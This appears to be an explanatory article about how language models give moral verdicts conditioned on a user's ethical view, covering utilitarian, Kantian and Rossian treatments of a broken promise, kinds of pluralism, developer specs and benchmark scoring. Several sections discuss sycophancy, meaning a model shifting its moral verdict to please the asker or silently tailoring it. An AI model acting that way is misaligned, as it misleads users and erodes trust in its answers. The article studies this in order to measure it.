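# Conditional moral judgments in language models: testing whether answers fit people with different ethical views

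## What a conditional moral judgment is

A conditional moral judgment is the verdict a language model gives on a moral question when it also has information about a person's ethical view or traits, such as that she is a utilitarian, a judge or a churchgoer. Such information sometimes comes up when people put moral questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models. Researchers study whether the verdict changes with the information, and whether it does so in a way that real people of that kind would recognise. They draw on rival theories from moral philosophy and on surveys of what people think.

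A woman has promised to spend Saturday helping a neighbour move house. On Friday she hears that a food bank needs a driver for Saturday. She cannot do both, and she thinks driving would do somewhat more good than helping with the move. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks whether she may break the promise.

### The promise under three moral theories

A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians judge a broken promise only by its later effects on people, so the promise has no weight of its own. Here, the neighbour may have turned down other help because he was relying on her. He will trust her less next time, and other people may come to trust promises a little less too. She should keep her word if those losses are larger than the extra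 good at the food bank, and drive if they are smaller.

A deontologist holds that some duties, such as keeping promises, bind even when breaking them would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes one common version, on which the woman owes something to the people she herself has made promises to, even if she could do more for others by neglecting them. So she should help the neighbour. Immanuel Kant did not allow breaking a promise to relieve distress. Some other deontologists let a duty lapse when keeping it would mean a calamity, though a food bank being short of one driver would hardly count as one.

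The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought that Kant and the utilitarians had both made morality too simple. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he gave the best-known version of moral pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral considerations, none of which always outweighs the others. He called these considerations prima facie duties, and they include keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, returning favours, doing good and not injuring people. Each counts for or against an act, and a person's actual duty is the act with the greatest balance of these considerations in its favour.

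Ross argued from a case much like the woman's, in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A and doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, with all other effects equal. A utilitarian has to break the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thought that on reflection we would not accept this, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise. The pluralist's verdict therefore depends on how much is at stake. Ross thought, for example, that someone who has agreed to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should miss the meeting if she could prevent a serious accident by doing so.

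Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal. Suppose that keeping the promise adds x units of good by strengthening trust between people, and that breaking it removes y units by weakening trust. The comparison becomes 1,000 + x against 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise wins whenever x + y is more than 1. Ross answered by increasing the immediate good of breaking the promise to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is tiny. Subtracting the y units of lost trust leaves 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping the promise produces, so the utilitarian must again break it for a tiny gain. The reply raises the amount of immediate good needed before a utilitarian breaks the promise, but there is still such an amount.

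Realistic cases of this kind are hard to find. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, grants that if the extra good is very small, nobody can be sure it exists, and if it is very large, most people would break the promise anyway. In her own example, a passenger on a delayed plane promises a stranger that she will post a bad review of the airline. Nobody will know whether she does, and writing it would make her slightly worse off. Liberman still sees a weak duty to write the review, but concedes that a committed utilitarian will not. This disagreement is useful for testing a model because it shows that the theories give different verdicts once the case description rules out side effects. If the description doesn't rule them out, a utilitarian worried about trust and a deontologist may both say to keep the promise, and the answer will not show which theory the model applied.

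Pluralists can also disagree with one another. Ross found no general rules for weighing the duties, beyond giving promises, reparation and gratitude a good deal of weight, and he called our judgment in particular cases "highly fallible". Two careful pluralists might disagree over a description like "somewhat more good". Blum observes that pluralists also disagree about how many basic values there are and which ones they are. A pluralist who does tell the woman to drive will probably add that she still owes the neighbour some way of making it up to him, which a utilitarian need not add.

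Utilitarians also disagree among themselves. Some apply the test of best consequences to rules instead of single acts. Liberman examines the philosopher Brad Hooker's version, in which an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone internalized it. Hooker thinks that code would not let people break promises whenever doing so did more good, because they would too easily persuade themselves that it did. The labels also overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) classes Ross's theory as a pluralistic form of deontology, so a researcher who sorts people into utilitarians, deontologists and pluralists has to decide whether Ross counts as a deontologist or a pluralist.

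### Advice, theory and prediction

Suppose the woman is a utilitarian and the chatbot knows it. Someone could be asking at least three different questions about her case, and the right answer to one may be wrong for another.

When a utilitarian asks "What should I do?", she wants advice about her Saturday, and her ethical view is one fact about her among many. An adviser might reason within her theory, point out a downside she has missed, or plainly tell her to keep her word. People disagree about whether her being a utilitarian should change the advice at all.

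Someone who asks "What would a utilitarian say?" is asking for a theory to be applied to a case. Everyone who asks about the same case should get the same answer, even a deontologist preparing for a seminar. The answer is right if it follows from the theory and the facts of the case, whatever a survey of people's opinions finds.

The question "What share of utilitarians would approve?" calls for a prediction about people, which a survey can settle. Suppose 70 out of 100 people who call themselves utilitarians approve of breaking the promise. The shares of each answer within this group, 70% and 30%, are the conditional distribution. The shares among everyone, utilitarian or not, are the marginal distribution. The 30 who disapprove have not necessarily misunderstood anything. Some may prefer rules to single acts, others may give more weight to lost trust, and a few may feel that a promise should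 be kept whatever their theory implies. A model that derived "break it" from the theory and then predicted 100% approval would be right about what the theory implies but wrong about how many utilitarians approve. A model could also make the opposite mistake if it learned from its training text that most people, utilitarians included, keep their promises, and then reported "keep it" as the theory's verdict.

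### Ethical frameworks and personal traits

The theory question makes sense because utilitarianism is a set of ethical claims from which verdicts follow, or nearly follow. A person's age, occupation or country doesn't imply any verdict about the promise. It can make a view more or less likely, but the link is usually weak. Religion is less clear-cut, since many religions teach something about keeping one's word, but we can't tell from someone's church attendance how far she accepts the teaching or how she would weigh it against a food bank.

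Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, that people with similar backgrounds still differ in their moral intuitions, and that what a demographic label means can change from one survey or social setting to another. They consider such labels most defensible for defining a group and checking a model against it, and less so as a guide to what a supposedly typical member believes.

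"What would a judge say?" has the same form as "What would a utilitarian say?", but judges are not defined by a moral theory. The question is best read as a request for a prediction about judges, and unless they agree, the answer should describe how their views vary. A model that gives one confident answer treats judges as if they all thought alike. The word "utilitarian" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the theory or to the people who accept it, so the same question can be about what the theory implies or what those people would say.

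### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Much of the research on these questions uses vocabulary from *Position*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024). They wanted models to serve people with diverse values and defined three ways a model might do so.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The woman would get the case for keeping her promise, the case for driving, and presumably Ross's view that it depends on how much good is at stake. Sorensen and colleagues connect this with advice because models often give advice that is confident but inconsistent.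 As a test of replies to "What should I do?", Overton pluralism checks whether a reply leaves out a reasonable view, but not whether a recommendation at the end is any good. It also doesn't depend on who is asking, so a utilitarian and a deontologist should receive the same set of answers. And if the range of answers counted as reasonable is too wide, the reply gives weak positions more credibility than they deserve.

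Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a specified perspective. Given a question x and an attribute a, the model should produce a response that is consistent with a or follows from it. If a is "utilitarianism", the model should answer as a utilitarian would. A changed answer passes only if it fits the attribute, so a model that says "keep the promise" by default but "break it" when the attribute is "deontologist" fails. Sorensen and colleagues note that a framework may leave only one faithful answer to a hard moral question, while a population may still disagree. The idea of a single faithful answer fits utilitarianism fairly well once the facts are fixed. It fits Ross's view less well, because "keep it" and "break it" can both be faithful to his view when the stakes are moderate, and a test that accepts only one will mark good answers as errors.

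Distributional pluralism is a match between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of answers in a given population. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for group g, and the right side is the share of people in that group who give it. If g is utilitarians, this tests "What share of utilitarians would approve?" In the imagined survey, a model that passed would call the breach acceptable in about 70 of 100 separate runs. The definition concerns how often the model gives each answer, which can differ from the percentage it would state if someone asked for one. How close counts as a match depends on the choice of distance measure.

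Sorensen and colleagues meant this third property for uses such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. It would make for strange advice. A chatbot that told 70 of 100 utilitarians in the same position to drive, and the other 30 to stay and carry boxes, would match the survey perfectly, but chance would decide which advice each person got. Variety also has no value of its own here. When the members of a group nearly all agree, a faithful model gives nearly the same answer every time.

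All three definitions concern a model that serves people with different ethical views, not a model that is itself a moral pluralist. A pluralist model might weigh the promise against the food bank as Ross would, and give the same verdict to everyone who asked, utilitarian or not. It would have a pluralist ethics but no steerable pluralism. Another model might apply utilitarianism for one user and Kant's ethics for the next without favouring either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) separates the moral claim that there are many values from the political question of how far governments may restrict people in living by their own. It adds that moral pluralism does not make every value system equally true. The two ideas meet in *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), which uses Ross's duties, including fidelity, as settings whose strength a user can specify.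 A high setting for fidelity should push the answer towards helping the neighbour. But the user supplies these weights, whereas Ross thought that finding them in each case was the hard part of moral judgment.

### The asker and the persona

A description given to a model, such as "a judge", can also be used in two ways. It can describe the asker, who is the person putting the question to the model, or it can serve as a persona, a description of a person or group whose answers the model is to give. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that research used "persona" for both, and divided that research into role-playing, where the model takes on a character, and personalization, where it adapts to its user.

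In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used the role-playing design. They prompted 15 models to assume particular characters and then gave them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey of people's moral concerns. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) had the model answer without an assigned character and varied the user instead. The simulated user mentioned an occupation once, spent four messages on ordinary professional reasoning with no moral content, and then asked how wrong one of ten acts, such as breaking a promise, seemed on a scale from 0 to 100.

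If a model is told to answer as a judge and its answers change, it has done what the prompt asked, and the remaining question is whether real judges would answer that way. If its answers change because the user is a judge, it has made a change nobody requested. This could be sycophancy, which means shifting an answer to please the asker without a reason that bears on the question. Fourie and colleagues say their experiment differs from studies of sycophancy because their user never states a moral position for the model to agree with, though the model could still guess one from the user's occupation.

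## When an answer should change with the person asking

Suppose a chatbot tells a utilitarian to drive for the food bank, and tells a deontologist in the same position to help her neighbour move. People who defend such answers usually argue that, because reasonable people disagree about ethics, an adviser with very many users should not impose one ethical view on them. They conclude that its advice should respect the framework each asker already holds.

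### Reasonable disagreement

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar apply the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of reasonable disagreement to tests of language models. They think reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. If so, much of the field has a problem, because 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed scored models against a reference answer, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts.

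Snoswell and colleagues warn that pooled judgments are often inconsistent, which is a problem if researchers let a majority decide the right answer. For example, three people might agree that the woman may break her promise if and only if driving would do much more good and a large gain in good is enough to override a promise. Ana accepts both points, so she says the woman may break it. Ben agrees that the gain is large but thinks a large gain isn't enough to override a promise, so he says she may not. Cara thinks a large gain would be enough but doubts that this one is large, so she also says no. Each person is consistent, but the group contradicts itself, because by two votes to one it holds that the gain is large, that a large gain is enough, and that the woman may not break her promise.

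The argument for conditional answers assumes only that people can disagree about a moral question without being careless or wicked. The question may still have a right answer, just as two careful doctors can disagree about a diagnosis when one of them is right. The assumption is hard to deny in the case of the promise and the food bank. It is much less plausible for torturing someone for fun, and Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases.

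### Whether advice imposes a view

A friend who tells the woman to keep her word isn't imposing his view on her, since she can ignore him and ask someone else. A chatbot's opinion is different mainly because so many people hear it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects AI to become the main way people learn about the world, including politics, and worries that it will change their beliefs in ways they don't understand. Stray writes about politics, but a slight bias towards keeping or breaking promises would also influence many decisions if one model advised millions of people.

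No developer can make a chatbot morally neutral. Fellows of FASPE, a programme in professional ethics, point out that choices about a model's training and standing instructions already contain moral assumptions. A chatbot that adapts to each asker also relies on a moral view, roughly that people should live by their own values. Someone who believes that God commands everyone to keep promises may well object when the chatbot helps a utilitarian break one. The best reply is probably that people who disagree about much else can still accept this view as a basis for living together. So it makes sense to ask a widely used chatbot to be cautious about pushing its own ethics, but not to ask it to have no ethics at all.

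### From restraint to adaptation

An adviser can avoid imposing a view without changing its answers to suit the person asking. It could set out all the reasonable views, as Overton pluralism requires, or ask the woman questions and leave the verdict to her. Stray proposes giving everyone the same answer, one that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their perspective, with equal approval on both sides. Under his rule, an answer that 70% of utilitarians and 70% of deontologists find fair ranks above one that 90% of utilitarians but only 50% of deontologists find fair. Read strictly, the rule also ranks the 70–70 answer above one with 95% and 75% approval, even though the second answer has more approval on both sides.

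The argument for restraint supports adaptation only if people also have some claim to advice in terms they accept. That premise has some merit, because a woman who thinks promises have no weight of their own will find little reason to act in "you gave your word", and she is the one who has to act on the advice and perhaps defend it. But this supports changing the reasons more than changing the verdict. A chatbot could tell both women to help the neighbour, and explain to the utilitarian that the neighbour has turned down other offers of help and to the deontologist that she owes him her help.

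### Objections and replies

If breaking a particular promise is wrong, it is wrong no matter who asks about it. Suppose a chatbot tells a utilitarian that the act is fine and tells a deontologist in identical circumstances that it is wrong. If moral claims can be true or false, the chatbot has told one of them something false. A relativist can reply that moral truth depends on a person's framework. But then nobody who follows her own framework could be mistaken, and many people ask moral questions because they suspect they are mistaken.

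A reply that requires fewer assumptions is to state the condition. "If only total well-being matters, you should drive" has the same truth value for every listener, and it doesn't claim that only total well-being matters. The objection therefore applies only to a chatbot that changes its verdict without naming the framework it is using. A person's beliefs can also change the facts of the case. If the woman would feel guilty for months after breaking her word, even a strict utilitarian has to count that guilt.

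Another worry is that adapting to the asker is just sycophancy. The two can look the same, because people often like hearing their own theory applied. They differ when the theory has an unwelcome implication. Suppose the utilitarian would much rather spend Saturday with her neighbour and hopes to hear that she should. If driving does more good overall, the answer that fits her theory is to drive, while the answer that would please her is to stay. Researchers can separate the two by building cases in which the asker's theory supports a different answer from the one she hopes for.

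Inferring people's values from their traits risks stereotyping them. Suppose 60% of churchgoers and 50% of other people disapprove of breaking the promise. A chatbot that assumes a churchgoer disapproves will be wrong about 40% of churchgoers, and it will be treating them all as alike. It could instead ask the user for her view in one sentence. Wu and Bodhwani's warning about demographic labels applies here.

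Some traits matter because they give a person different duties. If a judge asks whether she may accept an expensive gift from a lawyer who appears in her court, her job should change the answer, because judges have duties that other people don't, whatever most judges think about gifts. But an adviser who used her job to guess her opinion about promises to neighbours would be stereotyping her.

People may also want an adviser to challenge their view. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the view that moral advisers should act less like arbiters and more like facilitators, who get users to examine dilemmas and question their own assumptions. An adviser can do some of this within the user's framework, for example by pointing out to a utilitarian that she has forgotten how much her neighbour's trust is worth. But Ross's case of 1,000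 units of good against 1,001 challenges the theory itself, and an adviser that always reasoned as a utilitarian for utilitarians would never bring it up. One sensible compromise is to answer in her terms and then give the best objection to them. Someone who only wanted help applying her theory may find the objection tiresome, but she can tell the adviser to leave it out.

### How the wording of the question matters

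These objections have little force when someone asks, "What would a utilitarian say?" She has named the framework, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess it from her job or her church. People can give or accept an accurate account of what utilitarianism implies without agreeing with it. The answer should depend on the theory she names, so slanting it towards her own view would be a mistake.

The question "I'm a utilitarian. What should I do?" is harder to answer. The person asking has volunteered her view, probably because she wants the adviser to use it, so ignoring it would be odd. But she hasn't said she wants only a utilitarian answer. Her label alone won't determine the answer if driving would do great harm that her summary leaves out, or if she applies utilitarianism to rules instead of single acts.

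The argument is weakest when she asks "Is this wrong?" and the chatbot knows only from an earlier conversation that she is a utilitarian. She is asking about the act, not her theory, and she may even want to find out whether her theory has led her astray. A chatbot that gives her the utilitarian verdict without saying so assumes that her theory is right. It could instead say that the act is permissible if only consequences matter, that many people think keeping promises matters beyond its consequences, and which view it finds more convincing and why. That answer mentions her framework but would be equally useful to a deontologist.

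### Moral competence and steerability

Two groups of researchers have recently argued that tests should examine more than a model's verdict, and both arguments bear on whether the verdict should depend on the asker's view. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published their paper in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, they distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations). A model could perform well by repeating answers and commentary from its training data.

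Haas and colleagues want researchers to test for competence by varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details within each test question. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but not when it protects a surprise party, while lying on a Tuesday is no better than lying on a Monday. A competent model's answer should depend on the party but not on the day. Researchers could vary the asker's ethical view in the same way, but they would first have to decide whether that view is morally relevant. It arguably is when the person asks "What should I do?", but a philosopher who believes in a single moral truth would consider it as irrelevant to "Is this wrong?" as the day of the week.

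Haas and colleagues also describe a "problem of pluralism": morality varies substantially across cultures and areas of life. They don't think a clever test can remove this problem, and suggest that addressing it may require a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Such evaluations would help judge whether an answer is appropriate in a given place, but they wouldn't show how to answer a utilitarian in a country of deontologists, because a person's ethical theory can conflict with their culture's norms.

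Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether it is reasonable instead of whether it reaches a single correct verdict. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Within those limits, they think users or communities should be able to steer a model that acts on their behalf, a property they call reasonable steerability. Only 13 of the 69 papers they reviewed tested steerability, and those 13 had no common method for measuring it.

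Consistency and steerability can conflict. If a model gives a utilitarian and a deontologist different verdicts on the same promise, either their theories make the two situations morally different or the model has failed the consistency requirement. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking consistency under one framework at a time. A model answering as a utilitarian should treat a promise to a neighbour like an equally important promise to a cousin if the effects are equal. Researchers can then repeat the check with Kant's ethics. This method doesn't settle whether the asker's theory should affect the verdict.

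Snoswell and colleagues single out Rao and colleagues (2023) as an example of the steerability tests they want to see more of. Rao and colleagues put an ethical policy in the prompt and have the model reason from it. This has an advantage over guessing, because anyone can read the policy and check whether the verdict follows from it. In the woman's case, the policy might rank keeping promises above doing good for strangers, and the faithful answer would then be "help your neighbour". But a model that follows every policy equally well would also follow a bad one, so Snoswell and colleagues want steering to stay within commonsense bounds.

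Predicting what people will say about a moral question is also different from reasoning well about it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with a system that perfectly predicts people's answers in mathematics, including the common belief that division always makes numbers smaller. That system would accurately model people's beliefs without being competent at mathematics. Similarly, a model could predict exactly how many utilitarians approve of breaking a promise and still reason badly about promises.

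### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the Spec, a model should approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

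Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists objectivity among the user-level rules of the February 2025 version, along with presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and avoiding sycophancy. Users must override these rules explicitly, whereas context alone can override the weaker defaults that OpenAI calls guidelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this distinction unchanged in the new version. So a model should comply when a user writes "answer as a utilitarian would", but it should not switch to utilitarianism just because the user once mentioned admiring the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer.

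The new version also has a subsection on context, which covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. For moral questions, this is in tension with the default of objectivity. If the woman has said several times that she is a utilitarian, she fairly clearly prefers utilitarian advice, though she has never explicitly asked for it. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, and using it silently or naturally where possible. If a chatbot silently adjusts a moral verdict, the woman won't know that a deontologist would have heard something else, whereas silently adjusting a recipe for someone it remembers is a vegetarian seems harmless.

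Mowshowitz quotes another passage, which warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or time to think, and may raise such points, but it should not treat its guess about what she would decide as a decision she has made. Here the model should tell a utilitarian that her neighbour has turned down other help, rather than quietly answer as if she had already given up utilitarianism.

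Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. One such case is a utilitarian asking whether it is wrong to break a promise. The Spec is also a statement of aims, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect it.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the Spec's principles and rules of action. That emphasis presumably leaves more of the woman's case to the model's judgment. Honesty is a reason not to flatter her, and consideration is a reason to take her values seriously, but neither virtue settles when her utilitarianism should change the verdict.

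### Conditions for an appropriate shift

A model's answer should change only because of information that bears on the question, but models also react to trivial details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. If a verdict changes after someone adds "I am a utilitarian", researchers need to check that an irrelevant sentence in the same place doesn't change it too.

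Irrelevant details can also hide the relevant ones. Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people who had no training in ethics. When the case descriptions made the moral features plain, no model did worse than these people on any of five skills. When the descriptions mixed those features with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than the people at picking them out. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may do better. Almost everyone agrees that only relevant information should count, but people disagree about whether the asker's ethical view is relevant, especially when the question is "Is this wrong?"

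The answer should also shift in the right direction. If the asker is described as a utilitarian, an answer based on her own ethical view should move towards whichever act does more good. If a researcher rewrites the case so that keeping the promise does more good, the same description should move the answer towards keeping it. A model that simply associates utilitarians with breaking promises will fail on the rewritten case. For a pluralist, the right direction is open to dispute when the stakes are moderate, and for judges or churchgoers, researchers can only find it through a survey.

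How large the shift should be depends on whether the model is asked to predict people's judgments, explain the theories or give advice. Suppose 70% of utilitarians and 40% of deontologists approve of breaking the promise, a difference of 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 95% and 5% gets the direction right but triples the difference. If the model is explaining what the two theories imply, a complete reversal from "break it" to "keep it" could be correct. If a utilitarian asks for advice, it isn't clear that any survey should set the size of the shift, because the disapproval of 30% of utilitarians gives her no reason to keep her promise.

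Factual claims should stay the same for everyone. A person's ethics do not affect whether the neighbour has other help or how many people the food bank feeds. A chatbot may mention different facts to different askers, since a utilitarian cares more about the number of meals, but it should give everyone the same numbers. A reader's comment under the post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends that models explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments, which would make it easier to notice when a factual claim changes with the asker. There is little dispute that ordinary facts should stay the same, but philosophers who think that there are moral facts would say that the claim "breaking this promise is wrong" should too.

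An asker's outlook should not change the verdict on grave wrongs either. If a man says that his ethics permits slavery, a chatbot should not tell him that slavery is acceptable. Few people would object to that, but they disagree about which acts count as grave wrongs and who should decide. Popularity is a poor guide because slavery would have counted as acceptable in some societies, although Sorensen and colleagues treat popularity as one sign that an answer is reasonable. Utilitarians may also object to absolute prohibitions, because their theory could permit torture if nothing else would save a city. If someone asks what utilitarianism implies, a chatbot can explain this without recommending torture.

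## How to build the test and score it

Researchers need human answers to test a model's conditional moral judgments. They choose a set of dilemmas, sort people by ethical view and record how each group answers. Then they give the model the same dilemmas with a description of each group, calculate the share of its answers that goes to each option, and measure how far those shares are from the human ones. This method suits predictions, such as "What share of utilitarians would approve?", but not questions about what utilitarianism implies or requests for advice.

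### Choosing the dilemmas

Researchers look for contested dilemmas, because one on which everyone agrees can't show whether a model tells groups apart. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses 100 questions from a set on which American demographic groups often disagree, and 100 international survey questions on which countries disagree strongly. But a question that divides Democrats from Republicans may not divide utilitarians from deontologists, so a test of ethical views needs its own set of questions.

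Promise-breaking is less divisive than philosophy books suggest. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) tested statements about lying and promises for a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes, but dropped them, partly because few people of any persuasion think it is never permissible to lie or break a promise. The woman with the food bank is a better test case if researchers write several versions that vary how much more good she would do by driving, because utilitarians and pluralists like Ross disagree about how much that difference matters.

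The test also needs some dilemmas on which the groups agree. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model which invents differences on such questions amplifies stereotypes, and a test of only contested questions would not detect this. If researchers pick only the questions with the widest gaps in a small sample, some of those gaps will be due to chance, so they should measure them again with new respondents.

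### Classifying the respondents

The simplest way to find out whether someone is a utilitarian is to ask, and this works for philosophers. Kahane and colleagues asked 81 people with graduate training or jobs in moral philosophy to rate how close their views were to classical utilitarianism. The ratings correlated closely with their answers to the questionnaire (0.76, where 1 would be perfect).

Self-description works less well for everyone else. Many people who like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness reject utilitarianism once they hear that it could require killing a patient and using his organs to save five others. According to research that Kahane and colleagues cite, lay people who endorse utilitarian principles don't tend to reject the opposing deontological ones. People also often can't tell which principles their own judgments follow. Still, self-description is sometimes the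 right method. If the model's only information is that the user wrote "I'm a utilitarian", the natural comparison group is people who would write the same thing, however loosely they use the word.

The questionnaire that Kahane and colleagues built, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, takes a less direct approach. Respondents rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7, and the statements fall into two parts:

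- Impartial beneficence, with five statements, is about helping others without favouring oneself or people one is close to. The statements hold that one must give up a leg if nothing else would save another person's life, that we should feel obliged to donate a kidney, that we should care equally about everyone on the planet, that failing to help is as wrong as harming, and that it is wrong to keep spare money that an effective charity could use.
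- Instrumental harm, with four statements, is about harming some people for the sake of a greater good. They approve of harming an innocent person to help several others, a short period of political oppression if nothing else would secure people's well-being, torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, and accepting innocent deaths as collateral damage if more people survive overall.

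A consistent utilitarian accepts both parts, and among the philosophers the two scores were strongly correlated (0.75). Among 282 members of the public the correlation was only 0.14. Most lay people who care about distant strangers are therefore not especially willing to sacrifice anyone, and a single total score would group very different people together. For some comparisons, Kahane and colleagues split the 282 at the midpoint of each part. They called the 50 people who scored high on both "utilitarians" and the 118 who scored low on both "deontologists", but warned that these labels are for convenience. Another 67 scored high only on impartial beneficence and 47 only on instrumental harm. The choice of cut-off also matters a great deal, because 26% of the sample averaged above the midpoint of the whole scale but only 4%, or about 11 people, averaged 5 or more.

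Low scorers are not necessarily deontologists, because the scale isn't designed to distinguish between non-utilitarian views. They could be strict Kantians, pluralists like Ross, or virtue ethicists. To identify pluralists as a separate group, a researcher has to add questions, for example on whether several things matter morally and whether any of them always comes first.

Researchers can also infer people's ethical views from verdicts they have already given. Psychologists long did this with trolley cases, counting anyone who would kill one person to save five as making a utilitarian judgment. But this method can be circular. If researchers label people utilitarians because they approved of breaking a promise in three cases, high approval in a fourth case is partly a result of the sorting, and a model could predict it without any concept of utilitarianism. The method can also pick out the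 wrong people. Kahane and colleagues review studies that linked willingness to sacrifice one person with psychopathic traits and egoism, neither of which has much to do with caring about everyone equally.

The Oxford scale reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because its statements are also moral verdicts. For example, someone's rating of the torture statement will predict her answer to a dilemma about torture. Researchers can limit the problem by using questions on one subject to sort people and questions on another to test the model. They can also check whether the results hold when people are sorted by a second method.

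### Collecting answers and conditioning the model

People and the model should see the same wording and options. Wu and Bodhwani ask every study to state which kind of pluralism it tests, whose judgments it uses as the standard, how it sampled those people, how it obtained both sets of answers, and which measure tests the claim. Of the 70 works they reviewed in October 2026, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a human group to compare with. Some works tested more than one combination, and the total was 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and 4 of Overton pluralism. The comparison groups were whole populations, countries, or social or demographic subgroups. People sorted by ethical theory don't fit neatly into any of these, so much of what researchers know about scoring comes from tests on political parties and nationalities.

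The description given to the model can present the utilitarian as the person asking or as a persona for the model to adopt. Meister and colleagues used personas, telling models to simulate an answer from a group such as Democrats. In a second version, adding five similar questions with the group's real answers improved the predictions of four of the five models. But these examples also make the test easier, because a model given utilitarians' answers to five questions about lying can make a good guess about promises without any other information about utilitarians.

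Researchers should also run every dilemma with no description, to see the model's default answer, and vary the instructions, because the form of a question affects how models answer. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the Oxford scale to 15 models using six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. Suppose a model's real position on the seven-point scale is 3, but it leans one point towards high numbers. It answers 4 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale its position is 5, so it answers 6, which converts back to 2. Averaging 4 and 2 cancels the lean and gives 3.

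### Obtaining the model's answer shares

Each person in a survey usually answers a question once, and researchers count the answers. A model could answer the same question thousands of times, and there are several ways to work out its shares. Meister and colleagues compared three:

- Token probabilities. Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Researchers read off the probabilities of the option letters, such as A for "keep the promise" and B for "break it".
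- Thirty sampled answers. The model writes a string of 30 letters, as if 30 members of the group had replied, and researchers count them.
- A stated percentage. The model simply writes that, say, 30% would choose A and 70% would choose B.

These methods can disagree even when the prompt gives the model the answer. Meister and colleagues told models the exact probability of heads for a biased coin and asked them to simulate it. The models' token probabilities were still far from that value, but the strings of 30 flips they wrote and the percentages they stated were much closer.

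They then scored the models with total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's share. The score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the people and the model have no answers in common. The scores below are averages over three sets of questions, on American opinion, international opinion and interest in books.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70B |
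|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | not reported | 0.495 |
| Thirty sampled answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentage | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |

A baseline that gives every option an equal share, with no knowledge of the group or the question, scores 0.363. The raw token probabilities scored worse because they put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Earlier studies that relied on these probabilities therefore made models look less informed about people's opinions than they were.

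Meister and colleagues call the difference between the other two methods the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They divide the error of the 30 sampled answers by the error of the stated percentage and subtract 1, which gives 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude Opus. These models could describe a group's opinions better than they could imitate the group. Some of the gap may be noise, because even 30 random draws from the true human shares would have an average error of 0.115, while a stated percentage has no sampling error.

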